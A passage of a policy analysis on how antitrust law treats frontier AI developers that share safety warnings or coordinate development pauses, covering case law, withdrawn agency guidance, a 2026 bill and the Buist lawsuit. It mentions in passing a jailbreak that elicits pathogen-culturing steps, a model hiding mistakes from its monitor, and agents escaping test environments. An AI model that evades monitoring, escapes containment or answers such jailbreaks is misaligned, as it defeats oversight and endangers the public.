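Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A company cannot break section 1 by acting alone. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, but each company made its own decision, so there was no agreement between them. Felstead notes that courts have refused to infer an agreement merely because rivals watch each other and behave alike.

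Members of a sharing group who promise to exchange information have made an agreement. Courts can also infer an agreement when members regularly answer each other's questions. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their agreement in March 2025, so the legal question for them is whether that agreement is reasonable.

Courts condemn some agreements without asking whether the agreements did any harm. Under this per se rule, rivals who fix prices, divide up customers or limit output lose even if their motives were good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. If both sides make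 their case, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

An exchange of information can come under either test. If two developers swap price lists as part of a plan to fix prices, the swap is evidence of price fixing, which is illegal per se. Without such a plan, a court applies the rule of reason and asks whether the exchange itself weakened competition.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases, and they can recover three times their loss. If an arrangement cost customers $20 million, its members could owe $60 million plus the customers' legal fees. A customer could sue a sharing group even if DOJ had approved of it.

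### What makes an exchange unlawful

The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two early cases about trade associations. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), 365 hardwood producers with about a third of US output sent their association a daily report of every sale, including the price and the buyer's name. They also reported their production, stocks and price lists. The association circulated the details to all members, and its statistician urged them not to produce too much. The Court held the arrangement illegal.

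In *Maple Flooring* (1925), 22 companies that made about 70% of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring shared average costs, freight rates and figures on past sales. By the time of the lawsuit, the association's summaries no longer identified individual companies. Customers and the government could also see the statistics, and members did not discuss future prices at their meetings. The Court found no violation, even though the flooring companies had a much larger share of their market than the hardwood producers had of theirs. The two cases differed mainly in the data shared and in how members used it.

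Market structure was more important in *Container Corporation* (1969). Eighteen companies that shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the south-eastern United States had no association or formal scheme. They simply asked each other what they had last charged particular customers, and a company usually answered because it expected the same in return. Although they had not agreed to charge any particular price, the Court ruled against them, reasoning that when a few sellers dominate a market for nearly identical goods, knowing each other's latest prices tends to keep prices from falling.

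Some lawyers took *Container* to mean that any exchange of prices was illegal per se. The Court rejected that reading in *United States Gypsum* (1978), a criminal case about plasterboard makers who had phoned each other to check the prices they were offering customers. It said that exchanges can make a market more efficient, and that their effect depends mostly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It considered exchanges of current prices the most dangerous to competition.

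In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court weighed these considerations together. Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had exchanged detailed salary data through a consultant, and an employee sued, claiming that this kept pay down. The court considered how few employers dominated the market, how recent and specific the data were, whether employees could also see the data, and whether the companies met to discuss them. The data included plans for future salaries, employees had no access to the data, and the companies held meetings about them. The court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

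Exchanging information carries more antitrust risk for frontier developers because there are so few of them. But it helps that their products differ more than cardboard boxes do and that they publish many of their prices. Their most sensitive secrets are what they will release next and when. Suppose a developer plans to cut its prices in June because it expects a rival's new model in July. If it learns that the rival's model has slipped to October, it can postpone the cut, and its customers pay more all summer even though the companies never agreed on prices.

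If the developer instead learns that a certain trick makes the rival's model give instructions for culturing a pathogen, it can check its own model for the same weakness, and no customer pays more as a result. The information may be very recent and specific, which counted against the companies in *Todd*, but the developer can't use it to judge how hard it needs to compete.

Courts prefer exchanges of information that customers can also see, and this preference is harder to meet with safety information. Publishing a technique for misusing models before developers have blocked it would help people who want to use it. A sharing group could reduce this problem by publishing the details once a fix is in place, which would also make it harder to argue that the group existed to hide information from customers.

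Removing names from shared data may not be enough to make an exchange safe under antitrust law. Agri Stats, a data company, collected figures from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold the processors detailed reports that left out their names. DOJ sued in 2023, alleging that processors could work out whose figures they were reading and that Agri Stats had sometimes encouraged them to raise prices and reduce supply. DOJ also objected that Agri Stats sold the reports to processors but not to the businesses that bought their meat.

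Agri Stats has since settled, and a settlement sets no precedent, but anyone designing a channel for AI developers should take the allegations seriously. Sending data through an intermediary does not make an exchange lawful, and if only six or seven companies contribute, a report's technical details may reveal to members who wrote it.

### Why safety does not excuse weaker competition

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When DOJ sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and make bridges and buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the prediction was right, holding that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". If competition does make engineering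 unsafe, the remedy has to come from Congress rather than from an agreement among engineers.

In 1986 the Court took the same view of a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies. The dentists claimed that insurers might misread the X-rays and deny patients needed care. The Court answered that the dentists could not choose on their customers' behalf to give them less information.

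These rulings do not prevent companies from sharing safety information. A developer can argue that learning about a rival's failed test improves its own product or saves the cost of repeating the work, since both benefit competition. But it cannot argue that rivalry makes AI dangerous and that an agreement to compete less is therefore good for everyone, which is the main reason agreements to pause development are much harder to defend than exchanges of information.

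Some benefits of sharing are harder to classify. If developers warn each other about a jailbreak that gets a model to give pathogen instructions, their customers get a more reliable product, but most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have become ill, many of whom have never bought anything from an AI company. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that favours strong enforcement, wants the agencies to count only benefits "in the relevant market". A strict reading of that phrase would leave out the lives saved. That exclusion would make little difference to an exchange of jailbreaks, because a court weighs benefits only after the plaintiff has shown harm to competition, and such an exchange would probably cause none. It could matter a good deal for an exchange that also revealed something about release plans.

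### The guidance that the agencies withdrew

For almost 30 years, companies had a fairly precise recipe for a safe exchange. In their 1996 policy statements on health care, DOJ and the FTC described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. Except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey that met all of these conditions:

- A third party ran it, such as a consultant or a trade association.
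- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none of them accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Nobody could work out any one provider's figures from the results.

American Action Forum notes that companies in other industries followed the same rules. DOJ withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. DOJ had come to think that modern software could use old and anonymous data to predict what rivals would do.

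The agencies wrote these conditions for prices and wages, where the danger to competition is greatest, and a report of a failed safety test would not normally need to meet them. The conditions would have been of limited use to AI developers anyway. A warning about a jailbreak is of little use after three months, and an average of data from six companies would not qualify if one company accounted for 40% of it.

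The agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000, covered joint projects of every kind. Felstead describes two safety zones in them. One was for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. The other was for research projects when at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that frontier developers could have used either. The largest developers would surely have failed the 20% test, but a project between two of them might have met the research test, because several other companies do similar work.

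DOJ and the FTC withdrew these guidelines too, in December 2024. They said the guidelines relied on outdated methods and did not address newer technologies such as AI. They offered no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and past cases. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

Ferguson now chairs the FTC, which opened a joint inquiry with DOJ in February 2026 into whether to issue new guidance. In the FTC announcement, Ferguson said the earlier decision was "made entirely out of spite and resentment" and had left millions of businesses without guidance. The agencies asked which topics and technologies new guidance should cover, and named information and data sharing as one possibility.

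There was no sign of new guidelines by mid-November 2026. The agencies were still working on them on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that in early August the agencies had issued nothing on collaboration over AI security risks. In September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

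In 2014, DOJ and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. That statement remains in force, since the agencies left it in place when they withdrew the 2000 guidelines. It would help a developer that wanted to share the address of an attacker's server, but it is less clear whether it would help one that wanted to describe a jailbreak.

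### Should there be a safe harbour?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to create a safe harbour for companies that work together on AI safety and security. The safe harbour would exclude agreements on prices or output, and exchanges of competitively sensitive information that the project does not need. The institute argued that the 2014 statement focuses on technical details such as internet addresses and does not adequately cover jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It also argued that a safe harbour would reduce the need for heavy regulation.

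The American Antitrust Institute filed comments on the same day in May opposing any safe harbours in the new guidelines. It warned that companies can use a joint project to hide conduct that would otherwise be a crime. It also asked the agencies to drop the old guidelines' suggestion that antitrust enforcement may deter useful collaborations.

Each proposal goes too far in one respect. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants its proposed safe harbour to cover problems such as hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. But customers choose between AI products partly by how often they hallucinate, so the safe harbour would protect developers when they discuss one of the main things they compete on.

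The American Antitrust Institute's request to stop mentioning deterrence is hard to reconcile with testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, quoted in Just Security. Meserole said the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify attempts to copy their models through distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter such attempts. He speaks for companies that would like less legal risk, but his testimony is more direct evidence of deterrence than the earlier guesses about why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models.

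Guidance without an exemption may be a reasonable compromise. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took roughly this position, although the Chamber, a business lobby, does not name them or say how many there were. One pointed to a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent even the agencies from trading competition for safety, and worried that if the agencies made that trade, they could end up weighing many other social and economic goals against competition too.

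### Six examples, from low risk to high

No court has ruled on an exchange of AI safety information. The ranking below applies the factors from the older cases and assumes that the companies exchange information without agreeing on what to do with it.

| Information | What a rival could learn about competition | Risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Very little | Low | Describe the trick and the affected safeguard |
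| A near-miss report | Perhaps the name of a supplier or an unreleased product | Low | Leave out products, customers and contract terms |
| A safeguard method | How a developer makes its product safer, and perhaps at what cost | Low to moderate | Share the technique, leave out costs, and let each company decide whether to use it |
| Test results on an unreleased model | How capable the next model is, and roughly when it will be ready | Moderate to high | Share the failure without the overall scores, or wait until release |
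| A release date | When to expect competition | High | Do not share it |
| A training plan | The size, purpose and timing of future models | High | Do not share it; describe only the specific hazard |

Felstead thinks exchanges of incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The same should be true of exchanges of jailbreaks. Near-miss reports need a little more editing. For instance, the report on Irregular's misconfigured machines would have been just as useful without the price Anthropic paid for the tests or the name of the model being tested.

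A safeguard method is harder to classify under antitrust law because developers compete on safety as well as capability. A company that has spent a year building a better filter for dangerous requests may want to use it to win customers. If it voluntarily shares the method with rivals, their products improve and competition probably benefits. The antitrust risk grows if the companies also agree not to use anything better, or if each invests less in safeguards because it expects to receive the others' work for free.

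Test results on an unreleased model are the most difficult case, since the information most useful for safety may be the most commercially sensitive. If a developer finds that its next model hides its mistakes from the software that monitors it, a rival training a similar model would benefit from knowing this before release. But a full set of test scores would show the rival how strong the competing product will be, and learning that the model is nearly finished would suggest that it will launch soon. Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model could let a competitor infer such information even if nobody mentions a date.

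Sharing release dates and training plans carries the most antitrust risk and usually adds the least to safety. An exception is when a developer discovers that a training method makes models deceptive, since a rival planning to use that method would want to know at once. Even then, the developer can describe the hazard without asking about the rival's plans.

Much of the antitrust risk depends on how a message is worded. A researcher might want to tell a rival, "Our March release will explain how to culture a pathogen if you ask for it as a scene in a play, and our filter misses it." The warning is useful, but "Our March release" reveals a launch date. A lawyer could change that phrase to "One of our models" without removing anything the rival needs for safety. But reviewing every message takes time, and Just Security argues that busy researchers may decide not to ask for permission.

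### What developers could do under existing law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984 because it feared that antitrust lawsuits were holding back American technology. The Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify DOJ and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can normally recover only the actual loss, so the $60 million in the earlier example would fall to $20 million. A court can also make a plaintiff who sues frivolously pay the members' legal costs.

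The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing and the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". Felstead thinks it would probably cover developers who design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. The definition excludes exchanges about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the venture does not reasonably require, as well as agreements to divide up a market or restrict how members sell their products.

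The Act guarantees the rule of reason only to people making or performing a contract. Just Security concludes that the Act will generally not help with AI, because fast-moving researchers often have no time to draw up a formal agreement. This is a good objection when two researchers want to discuss something they found that morning, but it is weaker for a permanent group of companies. They could sign one contract that defines what they will share, notify the agencies once, and then exchange warnings as they arise. The government would publish the members' names and a description of the venture's purpose.

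Developers can also ask DOJ for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and DOJ replies that it does not intend to sue, that it does intend to sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter states only DOJ's present intentions and does not bind states or private plaintiffs. But having to describe the plan in detail would push companies to set limits on it. A ProMarket article warns that an AI security coalition could become a front for a cartel and recommends the procedure as a safeguard.

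In 2000 the Department of Justice told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity threats and weaknesses. The companies had promised not to discuss prices or other competitively sensitive matters. This is an encouraging precedent for AI developers, who could submit a similar plan limited to jailbreaks, near misses and safeguard methods.

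Felstead suggests that developers have not asked for such a letter because DOJ might refuse to state its intentions, which would leave them more worried. Just Security also reports that answers often take months. As with the research Act, though, a group would need only one answer for a standing programme. The agencies can also move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

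Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in Law360's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work under antitrust law than the debate over a waiver suggests. He seems right about ordinary safety warnings. The developers' reluctance to use the existing procedures is also a reason for caution about the claim that only a new law will get them to share safety information.

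### Felstead's reforms

Felstead proposes several reforms to reduce the legal uncertainty. Congress could amend the research Act to also cover certain pauses in development, or pass an exemption for AI safety information modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity Act. DOJ and the FTC could reissue their guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least a statement that they will judge such research under the rule of reason. DOJ could also invite developers to ask for business review letters.

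Guidance would be quicker than legislation, and the agencies could correct it more easily if companies abused it. But a later administration could withdraw it, as happened in 2024, and it would not stop private lawsuits. Cybersecurity companies got guidance in April 2014 but still wanted a law, which Congress passed 20 months later. According to Just Security, that law may not have changed what companies could legally share, but it made them much more certain about it.

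Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill along these lines on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about six kinds of AI risk without violating antitrust law. These include theft by hostile countries, help with making weapons, and the potential for AI to "substantially reduce" people's ability to monitor or shut it down. The Law Reform Institute, whose members wrote the Just Security article, advised the sponsors on the bill.

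The bill would protect some lessons that the 2015 Act probably does not. For example, a warning about accidentally grading a model's chain of thought would probably qualify, because that mistake can make the model harder to monitor, but a warning about ordinary hallucinations would not. Recipients would have to use the information for security purposes and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. These restrictions might reassure a developer that fears giving away its research.

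Under the bill, companies still could not exchange prices or costs, and they would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and almost solely for safety. A developer could therefore face an expensive lawsuit even if it eventually won. The bill also covers only antitrust law and would not create a privilege like the one hospitals have, so a supplier harmed by a failed test could still demand the warning as evidence.

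### European rules

Frontier developers also sell in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", which can involve much less than an agreement. If a company receives a rival's plans and stays in the market, EU courts presume that it took them into account unless it can show otherwise, for example by publicly distancing itself from the exchange. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice.

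The EU Court of Justice confirmed in *Banco BPN* (2024) that an exchange of information can be unlawful by its nature, even if it is not part of a wider cartel. Portuguese banks had told each other about their planned interest margins and their recent lending. When information is this sensitive, the authorities do not have to prove that customers paid more. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, this category includes future prices, business strategy, and future product features that matter to customers. An unreleased model's capabilities could easily count as such features, but a jailbreak in a model already on the market is much less likely to.

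Under EU law, companies can defend an exchange that restricts competition if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. The EU also exempts some joint research automatically, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which the leading developers would probably exceed. Developers above that limit would have to assess for themselves whether their exchange meets the four conditions, or ask the European Commission for informal guidance. The maximum fine for an unlawful exchange is 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

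## When sharing information becomes an agreement to slow down

Antitrust law leaves AI developers fairly free to warn each other about dangers, as long as each company decides for itself how to respond. But a good warning often gives the recipient a reason to delay a product, and two rivals that delay their products after a private conversation can look as if they agreed to do so.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model will explain how to culture a pathogen if the user asks for it as a scene in a play. The head of safety could send a rival any of these messages:

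- "This trick gets past our filter, so check yours."
- "This trick gets past our filter, and we are holding our model back until we fix it."
- "This trick gets past our filter. We will hold our model back if you hold back yours."

A developer that warns a rival to check its filter is only sharing information. If it adds that it is delaying its own release, it still asks nothing of the rival, but it reveals something about its release date that the rival doesn't need in order to test the filter. A promise to wait if the rival waits is an offer. If the rival accepts, the companies have agreed to restrict output, and courts usually condemn such agreements under the per se rule without considering how dangerous the models were.

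A rival can join an agreement without accepting in writing or even replying. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a cinema business wrote to eight film distributors asking them to set minimum ticket prices for later showings of their films. Each letter listed all eight as recipients, and the distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the plan with each other, because each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

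### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a detailed plan for developers to stop work together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a company whose model failed would stop training it and hold back similar models. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause similar work too. Nobody would publish related research during the pause, which would end once the models met certain safety thresholds. Telling other developers about the failed test is information sharing, but the antitrust problem depends on what they do afterwards and whether they promised to do it.

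Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. Under voluntary pausing, developers have no agreement or legal duty to pause, although the public may press them to. Felstead sees little risk in this version because there is no agreement. A company can pause like this after its own incidents. Fortune reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment.

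Voluntary pausing is lawful but may achieve little, since rivals can carry on. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 2023 open letter that asked every lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months. No lab paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

Under a pausing agreement, developers would sign a contract to have a third party test their models, tell each other about failures, and stop certain work until it was safe to resume. Felstead sees a considerable antitrust risk. The companies would be promising each other to limit research and supply, and a court could well treat that as an output restriction and condemn it per se.

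In the mutual auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor instead of a contract with its rivals. If one company's model fails the auditor's tests, the other developers doing similar work must also stop, even if their own models passed, so their customers wait longer because of a fault in somebody else's product. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend than a direct agreement, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failure still reduces another's output. *Interstate Circuit* suggests that separate contracts would not help much if every developer knew the others were signing the same terms.

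One possible defence, which Felstead raises as a question for further study, is that the auditor works like a standard-setting body. A 2004 law requires courts to apply the rule of reason to such bodies when they develop standards. But the law protects the body, not the companies taking part, so the developers would still be exposed to antitrust liability.

If a law required developers to pause, they would not violate antitrust law by obeying it. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely one in the near term.

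To work, a pause needs commitments, a duty to notify, a way to verify that others have stopped, and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Incident sharing mostly avoids this problem, because a warning about a jailbreak is useful even if the sender never learns what the recipient did about it.

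OpenAI's charter shows how a promise by one company can turn into an agreement. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and under the charter the companies would settle the details case by case. Felstead thinks such an arrangement might count as an unlawful restriction of output, though a lot would depend on its terms.

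### How a warning and a delay could become a lawsuit

Suppose one developer phones another on 1 June about the pathogen trick. The caller postpones its model launch on 3 June, the other company postpones its own on 5 June, and both release their models on 1 July. Neither promised the other anything, but a customer who learned of the call could still allege that the companies had agreed to wait.

Parallel delays alone would not be enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, because independent business decisions could explain the same facts. Plaintiffs need something more, such as evidence that the companies had a chance to make a deal or behaved in a way that would make little sense for a company acting alone. The phone call gave the companies that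 chance. The shared release date might be evidence of such behaviour, since a company with a working fix on 15 June would normally want to launch before its rival.

The recipient's best defence would be a test of its own. If its engineers tried the trick on 4 June and found that it worked, the company had a good reason to delay regardless of what its rival did. If they never ran the test, or the model passed, the delay is much harder to explain. A company that receives a warning should therefore record what it found and why it decided to wait, and set its release date without asking about the sender's.

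This complicates the case for privilege. The record that clears the company of conspiracy may also describe a dangerous flaw in its product. Hospitals can lose protection for a whole file by quoting the helpful parts in their own defence, and a developer with a similar privilege might have to choose between keeping its safety analysis secret and using it to show that it acted alone.

### The waiver request of September 2026

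Felstead quotes an essay, published before Anthropic asked for any waiver, in which the Anthropic Institute said the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The Institute explained that Anthropic would not do this alone because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what should happen next.

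A public offer to competitors can break the law even if nobody accepts it. The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under a separate statute, which private plaintiffs cannot use. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts. The FTC had accused Valassis of using a call with investors to offer its only rival an end to their price war. The comparison with Anthropic's statement is imperfect because that statement was part of a public policy debate, but both companies said publicly what they would do if their rivals did the same.

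Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face breach, and feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

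The essay asked developers to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but not to stop training models. Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The limits on progress raise an antitrust problem, because an agreement to improve products more slowly restricts competition even if nobody stops work.

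Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying it would help if the government mediated the talks "or at least" enabled them. He said officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

It is unclear how much that waiver would achieve. If it covered only conversations, developers could discuss limiting the pace of development but might break the law by agreeing to do so. If it also covered the resulting agreement, it would no longer be very narrow. The Department of Justice could not grant effective protection by itself because states and customers could still sue, so developers would probably need an act of Congress.

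Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but added, "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". That position is reasonable if the companies meant to exchange test methods and incident reports, which existing law probably allows, but risky if they meant to agree on how fast to develop their models.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers get less for their money.

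Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press coverage. It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared, according to the Associated Press.

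The plaintiffs cite as confirmation Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption, which he made two days after the essay, and a statement the next day by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief. Lehane said OpenAI had already been working with its rivals Google DeepMind and Anthropic for some weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that continuing without one shows intent.

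Lehane's statement is probably the most useful to them, because it concerns private contact between rivals and not just their public opinions. But it is far from proof of a deal to slow down, because companies can work together for weeks on safety tests without discussing when to release anything.

A court may also want to know what the companies agreed to. Amodei's essay proposed limits on the pace of progress, but companies can support slowing down in general without agreeing on what the limits are, when they begin or who enforces them. A vague understanding can be unlawful, but it is harder to prove than a contract with specific dates. The companies could add that much of what they said was asking for government action. Since the *Noerr* decision of 1961, antitrust law has generally let competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs accept that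 the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, but object to the companies making the arrangement themselves.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not need to, because under *Professional Engineers* even a sincere belief that competition is dangerous does not justify an agreement to compete less. To win damages, though, they would have to show that the slowdown happened and cost them money.

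If 20 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a slowdown made their service worth 5% less for six months, together they would lose $120 million. Treble damages would raise that to $360 million, and a court could order any one of the four companies to pay all of it. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which they could get by showing that they face a future loss.

None of the companies immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims as of early December 2026. The complaint may fail, but it has already shown that when a company openly raises the legal question, its doing so can be used as evidence against it. This gives developers a reason not to ask for guidance before they cooperate.

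### How officials and critics responded

Three days before the lawsuit, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Regulation could keep new competitors out, and an exemption could then let the existing companies stop competing with each other. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) describes his remarks as the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

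President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and that in October the administration described the request as digging a moat. This exemption is much broader than the waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" in Amodei's essay, and it is easier to see why officials would resist it.

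Ferguson's objection is serious when companies want to limit how fast they all improve. It is weaker against an exchange of warnings, which doesn't stop a new company from building a better model. A sharing group could still give its members an unfair advantage if it shut out smaller developers that needed the same warnings. Opening membership, or publishing each warning once members had fixed the problem, would address most of that concern.

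Some critics of the exemption still want the talks to go ahead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure AI safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". They object to letting the companies set the terms, so their position allows for a supervised exchange.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for the sake of safety. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but saw some value in guidance. One opponent thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with the safety concerns under existing law. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives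 would not protect the public. A supporter of guidance thought a business review letter would suit the problem well, but wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. At least one expert was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without one.

The Chamber asked about slowing down, so the answers are weak evidence of whether experts would also oppose protection for incident reports. Someone could reject an exemption for coordinated releases and still support a narrow law that let developers describe a jailbreak to each other.

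### The November proposals

Amodei returned to the subject in November with a plan that relied less on private agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace the development of the most capable models. Anthropic had already taken first steps in that direction, which Amodei described as "voluntary and unilateral". In Alaga and Schuett's terms, the plan combines legally required pausing with voluntary pausing, the two versions that carry the least antitrust risk.

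An evaluator who checks one company's safety work and reports to that company raises little concern. Amodei noted that a White House accord on superintelligence had advocated similar access across the industry. But if the same organisation worked inside several companies and told each to stop when another failed a test, it would raise the same problem as the mutual auditor.

Amodei did not ask for protection from ordinary lawsuits over harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that new rules should not weaken existing tort liability, and that a company should not escape liability just by complying with them. The 2005 Act likewise leaves patients free to sue hospitals.

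On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman also proposed pacing development by having labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Developers could follow these limits without much antitrust risk if Congress wrote them into law. But labs that adopted them by contract would be agreeing not to sell a better product until they had met a shared condition, which is close to the pausing agreement that Felstead considers so risky.

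### What the dispute means for incident sharing

The plaintiffs in *Buist* object to a slowdown, and their theory does not make it unlawful to tell a rival about a failed test. If OpenAI had privately warned Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic had then stopped its own cybersecurity tests, as it did after the public announcement, subscribers would have had little to complain about. Pausing a dangerous test is different from withholding a product, and Anthropic had its own obvious reason to pause.

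A lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down could also discourage lawful sharing of safety information. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can ask for messages between the companies' safety teams, including lawful ones, to look for signs of a deal. Developers have no special privilege to keep those messages out of court. Lawyers who expect such a request may tell researchers to write less or to stop writing to competitors at all.

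Developers can reduce this risk by keeping incident sharing separate from any talks about pace. The people who exchange warnings should not also negotiate release limits, and the channel's rules should forbid promises to delay. Developers could not then use the channel to organise a pause, but each could still learn about the pathogen trick, test its own model right away and decide alone whether to launch.

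## What AI developers already share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to warn each other confidentially about dangers in their models. The agreement's published scope excludes release dates and training plans. Developers also test each other's models, warn suppliers and victims directly, and publish accounts of their own failures. Outsiders can learn a good deal about these other routes but very little about what members have shared through the Forum.

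### The Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Sharing safety information was part of the Forum's job from the start, but the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before the agreement, the Forum tried some briefings on work that members were publishing anyway. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

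All six members signed the agreement, which is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

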